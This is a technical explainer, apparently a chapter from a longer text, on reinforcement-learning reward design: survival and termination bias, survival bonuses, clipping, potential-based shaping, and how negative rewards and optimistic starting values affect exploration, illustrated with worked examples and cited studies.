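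Robots can also stop moving when many of their rewards are positive. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid robot to follow speed commands over rough terrain. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The reward weights may be why. Standing upright and facing the right way can earn up to 3.1 per step, while following the commanded speed adds at most 2, and a fall puts all of it at risk. This is survival bias, although it looks the same as the inaction that penalties cause.

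The remedy was a bonus of 1.5 whenever the robot's forward speed was between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed. The wide range lets the robot slow down to place its feet, but it loses the bonus if it stops. A reward for getting closer to a target is more common, but the robot could not track its position.

### Survival bonuses

A survival bonus is a fixed positive reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. It shifts the per-step reward by a constant, which makes ending early less attractive by the amount calculated in the previous section. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The other reward terms rewarded forward speed and penalised effort, collisions and joints near their limits. They ran each setting ten times and excluded the bonus when comparing the trained policies.

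A bonus of 1 worked much better than the other two. With no bonus the robot learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. A simple calculation shows how a large bonus can have this effect. Suppose walking earns 2 per step after effort, with a 1% chance of a fall on each step, while standing earns nothing and is safe. With a bonus b and γ = 0.99, the values are

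walking: (2 + b)/0.0199

standing: b/0.01

Walking is better than standing only when the bonus b is below about 2. At b = 1, walking is worth 151 and standing 100. At b = 5, walking is worth 352 and standing 500. With no bonus, walking is worth about 100 and standing nothing, so a robot that falls forward has not found the best policy. Reda and colleagues attribute this to a basic gait being too difficult to discover without the bonus.

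The bonus also makes standing an easy policy to learn. When the policy in Reda and colleagues' experiments set target joint angles instead of torques, it could learn one fixed pose and collect the bonus indefinitely. They avoided this by first training the robot from a wider variety of starting positions.

One of Wang and Li's imitation rewards, e^D, had a similar fault. It gives the agent at least 1 per step, even if the agent behaves nothing like the expert. It scored about zero on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d, while three other positive rewards, which can fall to zero, scored above 1 on both. Wang and Li suspect that the guaranteed reward harms learning early in training. In a task that should end at a goal, such as the maze, a per-step bonus larger than the step penalty makes it best for the agent never to finish.

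### Clipping the total at zero

Designers can also remove termination bias by replacing any negative step total with zero. Ending early then never raises the return, because no remaining step can have a negative reward. LeggedGym-Ex extends legged_gym, the training code that accompanied *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). Its *legged robot config* documentation lists a setting for this, only_positive_rewards, which is on by default. Designers clip individual rewards for a different purpose, to steady the value estimates, an effect that *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) documents.

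In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) use zero-clipping to train policies for up to 50 robots. Their reward has two terms for following speed commands, two small survival bonuses and 19 penalties. They add up all the terms except one survival bonus, replace the sum with zero if it is negative, and then add that bonus. Without it, a robot whose every step came to zero would get the same total reward whether or not it fell. They also multiply the penalties by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot improves, so that clumsy movements early in training don't push every sum below zero.

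Clipping rewards at zero removes information about how bad a bad step is. The table shows the reward that different methods assign to a step with positive rewards of 2 and three different penalties.

| Total penalty on the step | Plain sum | Sum plus a bonus of 1 | Sum clipped at zero | 2 × e^(-penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +0.74 |
| 3 | -1 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 10 | -8 | -7 | 0 | +0.00009 |

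When a step's total reward is negative, clipping sets it to zero whether the penalty is 3 or 10, so the robot has no reason to reduce the larger penalty slightly. Clipping can also change which policy is best, because it favours concentrating penalties in a few steps. A robot that earns +0.5 on each of two steps has a two-step total of 1 with or without clipping. Another earns +2 on the first step and -10 on the second because it slams its legs into the ground. Its two-step total is -8 without clipping but +2 with it, so the violent movement becomes the better choice.

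### Multiplying by an exponential of the penalties

Multiplying the positive rewards by e^(-penalty) also keeps rewards positive, as the last column of the table shows. A larger penalty always gives a smaller reward, so steps stay ranked from good to bad. However, the differences between bad steps become too small to learn from. For example, reducing the penalty from 10 to 9 raises the reward by less than 0.0002.

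The product also makes a penalty's effect depend on success at the task. When the positive rewards are zero, the product is zero whatever the penalty, so a robot making no progress can thrash its legs without lowering its reward, but the same movement lowers the reward much more when the positive rewards are high. Adding separate exponentials, as in the pendulum study, avoids this problem because each penalty has its own term. Both methods make the reward positive at every step, so they replace termination bias with survival bias and suit walking better than tasks where the agent must reach a goal quickly.

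### Penalties for ending badly

The most direct remedy is a penalty for the unwanted ending itself, larger than the loss the agent would avoid by stopping. If a robot's expected reward is −0.5 on every future step and γ is 0.99, ending the episode now avoids a discounted loss of up to 49.5. A penalty of 10 would deter it only when 22 or fewer steps remained.

The size of the termination penalty needed depends on the other rewards, so a designer who increases an effort penalty may have to increase the termination penalty too. The termination penalty must also be added after any clipping at zero, or it will have no effect on a step whose total is already negative. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* leaves the termination term out of the list of rewards it sums.

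The designer also has to specify which endings to penalise. A walking robot should be penalised for falling, but not for reaching a time limit. Rudin and colleagues (2021) treat the two differently even without an explicit penalty. When time runs out, their program adds the estimated value of the steps that would have followed, but it adds nothing when the robot falls.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023), a four-legged robot learns to jump. In the first stage of training, it receives no reward until the episode ends, so it can't escape step penalties by crashing. But the final reward grows with the height of the jump, so a high jump that ends in a crash could still earn a large reward. The reward therefore includes a bonus for avoiding early termination and a penalty for causing it, both of which increase with jump height.

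If the penalty for falling is too large, the robot learns to stand still. In the earlier walking example, without a survival bonus, walking earned 2 per step with a 1% chance of a fall. A fall penalty of 200 reduces the average reward per step to zero, and with any larger penalty the robot scores higher by standing still. Early in training, a penalty of about 50 may be needed to keep the robot from learning to fall deliberately, so the workable range in this example is roughly 50 to 200. On harder terrain the upper limit drops because falls are more likely. With a 5% chance of a fall per step, standing still scores higher once the penalty exceeds 40, which is less than the robot may need early in training.

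## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Survival bonuses, clipping and termination penalties need careful tuning because each can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping adds guidance without that risk, as long as the designer follows its rules exactly. The rules came from a failed attempt to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

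Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back, so another lap always increased the return.

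Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a row of four squares with a goal at the end to illustrate the problem. Reaching the goal gives 100, every other move gives -1, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back still gives -1, so an agent that steps forward and back gains 1 each time. It can do this forever, and its return eventually exceeds anything it could get by finishing.

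The remedy is to subtract as much reward for a move back as the designer adds for a move forward. Klassen gives the four squares scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in score to the reward for each move. A move forward still gives +2, but a move back now gives -4. Stepping forward and then back gives a total of -2, the same as without shaping.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The score is called a potential, written Φ(s) for state s. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add the shaping reward

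F = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

to every step from a state s to a next state s' without changing which policies are best. The proof needs only a sum. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. Over T steps the sum is γ^TΦ(s_T) - Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, leaving only -Φ(s₀).

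The starting state is fixed before the agent does anything, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly best policy remains nearly best. Every action value in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between action values don't change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against a common misreading of this result. The cancellation guarantees that no policy can raise its total by looping, but single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards.

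A shaping reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state must also have the potential form if it is to leave the best policy unchanged whatever the environment's transitions and rewards. The only exception is a positive rescaling of all rewards. Any other shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Shaping rewards that don't come from a potential may still be harmless in a particular environment. With a bonus of 1.9 per forward move instead of 3, Klassen's agent would lose 0.1 by stepping forward and back, so going straight to the goal would still be best. But if the row were longer and had a chute that carried the agent back ten squares in one move, ten forward moves would give 0.9 each and the chute would give −1, so each lap would gain 8. If the bonus came from a potential that rises by 1.9 per square, the chute would give −20 and each lap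 would lose 11, which is 1 per move.

Grześ (2017) reaches the same conclusion in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* by writing the task as a linear program. Potential-based shaping cancels out whatever the transition probabilities are, while any other form must be chosen to fit them. For designers who know the task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve its best policies.

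### A distance potential with a step penalty

Suppose an agent receives -1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. When the agent is 50 steps from the goal, the potential is -50, and the rewards are as follows.

| Move | Shaping reward | Shaping reward plus step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 0.99 × (-49) + 50 = +1.49 | +0.49 |
| Standing still | 0.99 × (-50) + 50 = +0.50 | -0.50 |
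| One step away | 0.99 × (-51) + 50 = -0.49 | -1.49 |

When the potential is negative, discounting gives the agent a bonus for standing still. The shaping formula adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current state. If the agent stays in a state with a potential of −50 and the discount factor is 0.99, the shaping reward is −49.5 + 50 = 0.5.

The bonus doesn't make waiting worthwhile, because an agent that moves closer receives the same total bonus. The next table compares four behaviours starting from a distance of 50. All figures are discounted, and the goal has a potential of zero.

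| Behaviour | Total shaping reward | Total step penalties | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | +50 | -39.5 | +10.5 |
| Take one step away, then walk to the goal | +50 | -40.7 | +9.3 |
| Wait ten steps, then walk to the goal | +50 | -45.3 | +4.7 |
| Stand still forever | +50 | -100 | -50 |

An agent that stands still forever collects 0.50 per step, which adds up to 0.50/(1 - 0.99), or 50. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects larger rewards for 50 steps, and these also add up to 50. A detour only adds step penalties, as it would without shaping.

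Individual rewards can still look wrong. At a distance of 150, the shaping reward is +1.50 for standing still and +0.51 for a step away, so an agent that stands still gains half a point per step even after the step penalty. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some rewards with the wrong sign when the task is discounted. Small retreats earn a positive shaping reward if the potential is negative, and small advances earn a negative one if it is positive. At a distance of 50, any retreat of less than about half a step earns a positive shaping reward, which matters for a robot that moves in small increments.

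Some designers drop the γ from the formula and use Φ(s') - Φ(s), so that standing still gives zero shaping reward. But this adds (1 - γ)Φ(s') to the shaping reward at every step, and these extra terms don't cancel. With the distance potential, they further penalize the agent for being far from the goal, and with a potential that is positive near the goal, they reward the agent for staying there.

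Ng, Harada and Russell suggested a better potential, the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward, including the step penalty, is then 0 for the best move and negative for any other. In the example above, the value at a distance of 50 is -39.5, and the three moves from there give shaped rewards of 0, about -0.6 and about -1.2. A designer rarely knows these values in advance, since finding them amounts to solving the task, but a rough estimate can still help.

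Klassen describes how the three tested this in a square grid with -1 per step and no discounting. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated a state's value as minus its distance to the goal in horizontal and vertical moves, divided by 0.8, and tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order, and they based the potential on how many flags remained. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvement in training efficiency on such grids as great when the potential suits the task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for a Q-learning agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's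 starting estimates.

### A constant shift as a potential

A constant shift is a special case of this shaping, as Müller and Kudenko point out. If every state has the same potential Φ, the shaping reward on every step is γΦ - Φ, or (γ - 1)Φ. To add c to every step, the designer therefore needs

Φ = c/(γ - 1)

For a shift of -1 with γ = 0.99, the potential is +100, and each step gives 0.99 × 100 - 100 = -1.

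The shaping reward on the last step of an episode is 0 - 100 = -100, not -1, because a state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero, as the next subsection explains. The discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to exactly -100 for an episode of any length. A longer episode has more step penalties, but its final penalty is discounted more heavily, and the two effects cancel.

An ordinary shift of -1 also gives -1 on the last step, where the safe version gives -100, so it is equivalent to the safe version plus a bonus of 99 for ending the episode. The bonus is the same for every ending, and discounting makes it worth more the sooner the episode ends. This is the termination bias described in the previous section, expressed as a single reward. With a shift of +1, the safe version would give +100 on the last step, so the ordinary shift is equivalent to adding a penalty of 99 for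 ending the episode.

Without discounting, no constant potential can produce a shift, because γΦ - Φ is zero for any Φ.

The final penalty of 100 also stops the shift from favouring speed. The safe version gives an agent that finishes in 10 steps the same total as one that finishes in 1,000. If the original reward did not depend on speed, the shaped reward doesn't either. A designer who wants speed to matter has to change which policy is best, and then check that the new best policy is the intended one.

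### Endings and time limits

When an episode ends after N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^NΦ(s_N) - Φ(s₀). Grześ points out that the first term depends on where the episode ends, and therefore on what the agent does. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with zero potential, so it gets 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. It prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

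Grześ had earlier proposed making the shaping reward zero on the final step. That doesn't work, because the states just before two endings could differ in potential as much as the endings themselves, and the agent would keep the shaping reward for getting there. Setting the potential of the final state to zero works because the last step then cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated, whether positive or negative.

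The refund can look like a mistake because it rewards the agent for falling into a pit. In the earlier example, the agent is 10 steps from the goal and 2 steps from a pit. If the pit lies in the opposite direction from the goal and there is no discounting, the distance potential gives the agent -1 for its first step towards the pit and 0 - (-11) = +11 for falling in. The total is +10, the same as for taking ten steps to the goal. Removing the +11 would add a penalty for the pit, which may be a good idea but changes the task. Keeping it can cause trouble early in training, because an agent that has never seen the goal finds a large reward in the pit.

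With several agents, shaping can create a new equilibrium if a final state has a non-zero potential. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the agents can end in states worth +10, +9 or -10. No equilibrium of the original game leads to the state worth -10, but shaping creates one that does if that state's potential is large enough.

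Time limits raise the same issue, because an episode can then stop in any state. Grześ requires the potential to be zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if that state keeps its usual potential when an episode continues past it. This is correct when the learning program treats a time-out as an ending. Some programs instead add the estimated value of the steps that would have followed, as Rudin and colleagues did for their walking robots. That estimate is learned from shaped rewards, so it is already lower by the potential of the last state. The difference cancels the leftover term, so the designer should keep the usual potential.

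Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, object that a final potential of zero can remove useful guidance in tasks where only reaching the goal gives a reward. With a final potential of zero, every episode's shaping rewards add up to -Φ(s₀), so all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. For example, suppose an agent starts 50 steps from the goal, with the distance potential and no discounting. Its total is +50 whether time runs out 5 or 95 steps from the goal. If the last state kept its potential, the totals would be +45 and -45, and the agent could tell which attempt was better. The rewards on individual steps still differ, so shaping can help at first, but the help fades as the agent learns to expect the final shaping reward that cancels those differences.

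Their solution is to train two learners on the same experience. The first receives shaped rewards with non-zero final potentials and chooses the actions. The second receives only the original rewards. The first learner may learn the wrong policy, but it is only used to explore. The second converges to the best policy of the original task if its learning method can use another policy's experience and the first learner keeps trying every action. The simplest form of REINFORCE would not work as the second learner, because it has to learn from its own actions.

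### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') - Φₖ(s)

The potential added on arrival at step k is the same one subtracted on departure at step k + 1, so the terms cancel as before.

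Many learning programs store past steps and reuse them, which can break this pairing. Suppose the program stored a step from distance 50 to distance 49 when the potential was minus the distance, and the potential has since doubled. If the program updates only the arrival term, the shaping reward becomes 0.99 × (-98) + 50, or about -47, for a step in the right direction. Bahrpeyma recommends distinguishing this error from recomputing both terms with the latest potential, which gives +2.98. Recomputing both terms is ordinary potential-based shaping at any one moment, but the agent's rewards change with every update, and the theorem doesn't show that learning will converge.

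Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. They prove that learning with a table converges to the right ranking of actions if η lies between -1 and (1 - γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005, but in experiments on 40 Atari games they tried factors from 0.5 to 10 and found that about 2 worked best overall. The experiments show that the method can speed up learning with neural networks, but the proof doesn't explain why it is stable in that setting.

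*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) derives the potential from the choices of a small model that can interpret images. The model compares pairs of pictures of a robot arm and chooses the one closer to completing the task, and a neural network learns a score from these choices to use as the potential. Because reaching the goal is worth 1, Müller and Kudenko keep the score below 0.9. They also set it to zero in terminal states. On two tasks the model's choices were no better than chance, yet the agents did at least as well as agents without shaping. In a door-opening test where every choice was wrong, the agents were slower at first but eventually learned the task. Using the same kind of score directly as an extra reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

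### Advice about actions

A potential that depends only on the state can't express advice such as "turn left here". Wiewiora and others therefore extended the potential to state-action pairs, written Φ(s, a). The terms still cancel except for -Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Each learned action value is therefore too low by Φ(s, a).

In the earlier fork example, going left has an action value of -8 and going right -12. If the designer advises going left by giving it a potential of 5 and right a potential of 0, the agent learns values of -13 and -12 and goes right, against the advice. The agent has to add the potentials back when it chooses, which restores -8 and -12. The advice can then guide early choices without affecting the final ranking.

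In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any extra reward into a potential of this kind. A second learner adjusts Φ(s, a) over time until the shaping reward on each step equals the extra reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues found in 2022 that this method can change the best policy. The algebra above shows how. Once the second learner has succeeded, the agent receives the task reward plus the extra reward. The learned potential of an action is minus all the extra reward expected after it, which differs between actions. An agent that doesn't add back the current potential will therefore learn the policy that maximises the two rewards combined, even if that policy isn't the best one for the task.

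Behboudian and colleagues proposed multiplying the extra reward by a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0 before training ends. Like the temporary reward that Rudin and colleagues gave their robot, this is safe because only the task reward remains by the end. But the agent must then unlearn any bad habits without guidance, and it needs enough time to do so.

### Rewards for novelty

Designers often give an agent an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning program generates itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. Such bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen, so they rarely have the potential form. They can also distract the agent. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must survive a long series of dangers before scoring, agents with a novelty bonus tend to seek out risky situations, such as dancing around skulls.

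One way to keep a bonus from changing the best policy is to subtract it later. Forbes and colleagues compare two methods that do this. The first subtracts all the novelty bonuses at the last step of the episode. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted has to be larger than the bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires subtracting about 2.7 after 100 steps or about 23,000 after 1,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long, the agent trained this way never scored a point. The second method subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of one step worked best, but the agent still did worse than with a bonus that was never subtracted, probably because it lost each bonus almost as soon as it got it.

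They also tested Behboudian's fading coefficient. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the coefficient approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

Their own method keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonus, and corrects the bonus only when it would change which actions look better than the current policy. The bonuses don't have to add up to the same total for every action. Suppose the agent at the fork chooses each branch half the time, so its average task return is -10. Going right earns a novelty bonus of 7, going left earns none, and there are no later bonuses. Without a correction, right would be worth -5 and left -8. The method cuts the bonus for going right to slightly below 5.5 and gives going left a bonus of 1.5. Left is now worth -6.5 and right slightly less, so the agent prefers left but still has a strong reason to explore.

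This is consistent with the claim that the potential form is necessary, because that claim concerns shaping rewards that must be safe without any knowledge of the task, while this correction uses the agent's estimates of the task's values. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than the plain novelty bonus. The basic version beat the earlier safe methods, but its advantage over the plain bonus was less certain.

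### A preference that shaping cannot create

If the task reward doesn't favour the goal over another ending, potential-based shaping can't make the agent favour it either. Müller and Kudenko derive this from their conditions for effective shaping, under which entering the goal should look attractive and entering any other terminal state should not. When terminal states have zero potential, both conditions can hold only if the task reward is higher for reaching the goal than for reaching any other terminal state.

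In the original maze, the returns were -20 for the exit and -3 for the pit. With a potential based on distance to the exit and no discounting, shaping adds 20 to both returns. Walking to the exit now gives 0 and jumping into the pit gives +17, so the pit is still better by 17. The designer could reverse this by giving the pit a large negative potential, but that would be a hidden penalty for falling in. It is simpler to add the penalty to the task reward directly, where anyone can check that it exceeds 17.

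## How negative rewards drive exploration

A step penalty can change how an agent explores even when it doesn't change which policy is best. When value estimates start at zero, a reward of -1 per step makes the actions an agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't. A designer can get much the same effect by raising the starting estimates instead of lowering the reward.

### How a penalty makes untried actions look best

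Suppose a greedy Q-learning agent in a maze comes to a junction of three passages. Every estimate is 0, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and each step gives -1. The agent takes the left passage. The target for that move is -1 + 0, so the estimate for the left passage drops to -0.5 while the other two stay at 0. On its next visit the agent takes one of the other two, and on the visit after that, the last one. It has tried all three passages in three visits without making a random move.

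The estimates also guide the agent to untried actions further away. Suppose all three passages stand at -0.5. The left one leads to a cell where the agent has tried everything once, and the right one leads to a cell with an untried action. If the agent goes left again, the target is -1 - 0.5 = -1.5, and the estimate falls to -1. If it goes right again, the target is -1 + 0 = -1, and the estimate falls only to -0.75. The agent then prefers the right passage to the left one, because an action beyond it is still untried.

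With a reward of +1 for leaving the maze and 0 for every other move, the estimates stay at 0 until the agent first gets out, so it is as likely to take a passage it has taken a hundred times as a new one. When it gets out, only the estimate for the last move changes, to 0.5. The estimate for the move before that stays at 0 until the agent makes that move again.

Optimistic initial values are starting estimates that are higher than the true values. With a reward of -1 per step, every true value is negative, so a value table initialised to zero is optimistic even if the designer did not intend it.

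### Exponential and polynomial search times

Exploration can take much longer without negative per-step rewards. Suppose each cell in a 20-cell corridor offers two moves, one to the next cell and one back to the first. An agent rewarded only at the end, with value estimates starting at 0, chooses at random until its first success. It has to make 20 correct moves in a row, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and each extra cell doubles that number.

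With a reward of -1 per step, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, a greedy Q-learning agent gets out in fewer than 700 steps. Its estimates can never fall below the true values, which add up to -630 over the 40 possible moves. Each step lowers the sum of the estimates by 1, apart from terms that cancel between one step and the next. The agent can therefore take only about 630 steps before it gets out, plus a few for wrong moves in the first cell, which leave it where it is.

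Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that the number of steps this kind of agent takes to reach the goal grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states in the task. They assume that each action always has the same result, that the agent can tell which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the environment doesn't change.

No method that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst case. Koenig and Simmons show this with a row of states, each with one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. In each state, an unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to walk forward again after each one. With 100 states, that takes 166,650 steps.

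Learning a map can still help in other tasks. In one task with 101 states, Q-learning can take 62,475 steps or more, while an agent that remembers where each action led and follows the shortest known path to the next untried action takes at most 3,974.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge takes polynomial time on goal-directed exploration problems if the designer either penalises every action or changes the starting estimates. Earlier researchers had concluded that it takes exponential time.

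The proof doesn't carry over to tasks with random outcomes. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a few unlucky outcomes can push the estimate for the best action below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try that action again. They prove that this is unlikely on any given update if the estimates start high and the learning rate is small and constant. But the required rate can be tiny. With values of at most 10, γ = 0.9, an allowed error of 1 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, their formula gives about 0.00004. They used 0.05 in their experiments, so their proof doesn't cover the good results they got there.

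In one of those experiments, the agent started between two goals, an easy one worth 1 and a harder one worth 10. Agents with low starting estimates quickly settled on the easy goal and took an extremely large number of attempts to switch to the harder one, even though one action in ten was random. An agent that acted entirely at random found the better policy sooner. Agents with optimistic starting estimates did best, and their lead grew with the size of the task.

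### Choosing the reward and the starting values together

In *Reward function and initial values* (2006), Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derived the threshold above which initial value estimates are optimistic. If every step short of the goal gives a reward r, the threshold is r/(1 - γ), the return of an agent that never reaches the goal. An estimate that starts at Q₀ moves a fraction α(1 - γ) of the way towards this threshold on its first update. If Q₀ is above the threshold, the values of tried actions fall below those of untried ones, and the agent explores systematically. If Q₀ is below it, the values of tried actions rise and the agent repeats them, which they call "moving round in circles". If Q₀ equals the threshold, the agent moves at random.

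The table applies the rule with γ = 0.9.

| Reward per step | Threshold | Start at -20 | Start at -10 | Start at 0 | Start at +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -10 | repeats | random | explores | explores |
| 0 | 0 | repeats | repeats | random | explores |
| +1 | +10 | repeats | repeats | repeats | random |

Subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect on early behaviour as adding 10 to every starting estimate. The reward for reaching the goal must also be above the threshold, or the best policy is to avoid the goal.

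Matignon and colleagues tested the rule in a 20-by-20 maze where moves went astray 40% of the time. The goal gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave 0. Agents with starting values above zero found the goal faster in the first attempts than agents with starting values of zero. After that, they took more steps per attempt because they were still trying other routes, and higher starting values increased the number of steps further. Agents with starting values below zero took too long to reach the goal, so there are no results to compare. Matignon and colleagues therefore recommend starting values only slightly above the threshold.

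They also tried to guide the agent with a penalty on every step equal to the square of its distance to the goal. The agent learned to enter dead ends close to the goal and, after a number of attempts, could no longer get out of them. The researchers treat this as a fault in learning, but the penalty can also change which policy is best. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays forever at a distance of 2 receives a penalty of 4 per step, for a discounted total of 40. A way out that first takes it back to a distance of 6 gives a total of about 103, so staying is better.

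Putting the guidance into the starting estimates worked better. Cells near the goal started with higher values than distant ones, by at most 0.001. The agent learned much faster. It also had no trouble with dead ends, even where the guidance pointed into one, because later updates overwrite the starting values.

### Shaping as a change of starting values

Guiding an agent through its starting values has the same effect as potential-based shaping. Wiewiora proves this by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ. The second receives only the task's own rewards, but its estimates for each state s start higher by Φ(s). If both agents go through the same experiences with the same learning rate, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

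For example, suppose the agent is in a cell with potential -5, each step gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. A step forward leads to a cell with potential -4. The first agent gets a shaped reward of -1 + 1 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The second agent's target is -1 - 4 = -5, which equals its current estimate. A step back leads to a cell with potential -6. The first agent gets a shaped reward of -1 - 1 = -2, and the second agent's target is -1 - 6 = -7. With a learning rate of 0.5, both estimates fall by 1.

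The two agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This holds for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, one that does so with occasional random moves, and one that uses a softmax, but not for one that chooses actions in proportion to their estimates. The result extends to related methods that update estimates from one step to the next. It fails if the potential changes during training, as Müller and Kudenko note.

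A potential can therefore make exploration worse. If it lies far below the true values, the agent starts with pessimistic estimates and repeats whatever it tries first, even though the best policy is unchanged. Wiewiora warns designers to choose the potential carefully and suggests that, when the estimates are stored in a table, they use the potential as the table's initial values instead of shaping the reward. A constant shift in the reward also acts like a change in the initial estimates, since the previous section showed that it equals a constant potential except on the last step. With γ = 0.99, a shift of -1 acts like starting every estimate 100 higher.

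### Shifting rewards in deep networks

A designer can't easily choose a neural network's starting value estimates. An untrained network usually gives estimates near zero for every state, and training it on one state changes its estimates for others. Sun and colleagues therefore shift the rewards instead. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the true values by 50, so a network that starts near zero starts about 50 too high.

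They first checked the idea with ordinary Q-learning in mazes. A negative reward shift made no difference in mazes up to 10 cells wide, where random moves are enough to find the goal, but it helped considerably in mazes 15 and 20 cells wide.

The deep-network experiments used DQN, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The tasks were Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and four navigation tasks from MiniGrid. Shifting rewards by -0.5 improved on plain DQN.

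They also tested TD3, a method for actions that vary continuously, such as motor torques. They trained three value networks on the same stored experience, with reward shifts of -0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy in each episode. This beat plain TD3 on all five simulated walking and running tasks. It also beat a similar method with three unshifted networks on most of the tasks, so the extra networks alone don't explain the gain. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure that earns about 5 per step when it moves well, a single shift of -5 raised the final score by 60%, and a shift of +5 lowered it.

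The equivalence is looser for a deep network than for a table, because it depends on estimates staying near their starting value in states the agent has not visited. Sun and colleagues call this a mild assumption. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues find that optimism in a deep network can disappear quickly unless the designer takes steps to preserve it. Their method estimates which actions are unexplored and explicitly keeps their values high. A reward shift does not do this, so if a network learns that a hundred visited cells have low values, it may also predict a low value for an unvisited cell, and the agent then has less reason to go there.

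### Why a positive novelty bonus can reduce exploration

By the same reasoning, a reward for novelty can discourage exploration. Random network distillation (RND) is a common way to compute such a reward. It trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights are fixed. The reward is the prediction error, which is near 0 in familiar states and high in new ones.

At the start of training every state is new, so Sun and colleagues treat the bonus as a shift of about +1 on every step. Suppose the estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent's first action gets a bonus of 1, which raises that action's estimate to 0.5, while untried actions stay at 0. The agent then repeats the first action until the bonus has faded enough for that action's estimate to fall. An untried action may earn a larger bonus, but the agent can't learn that without taking it.

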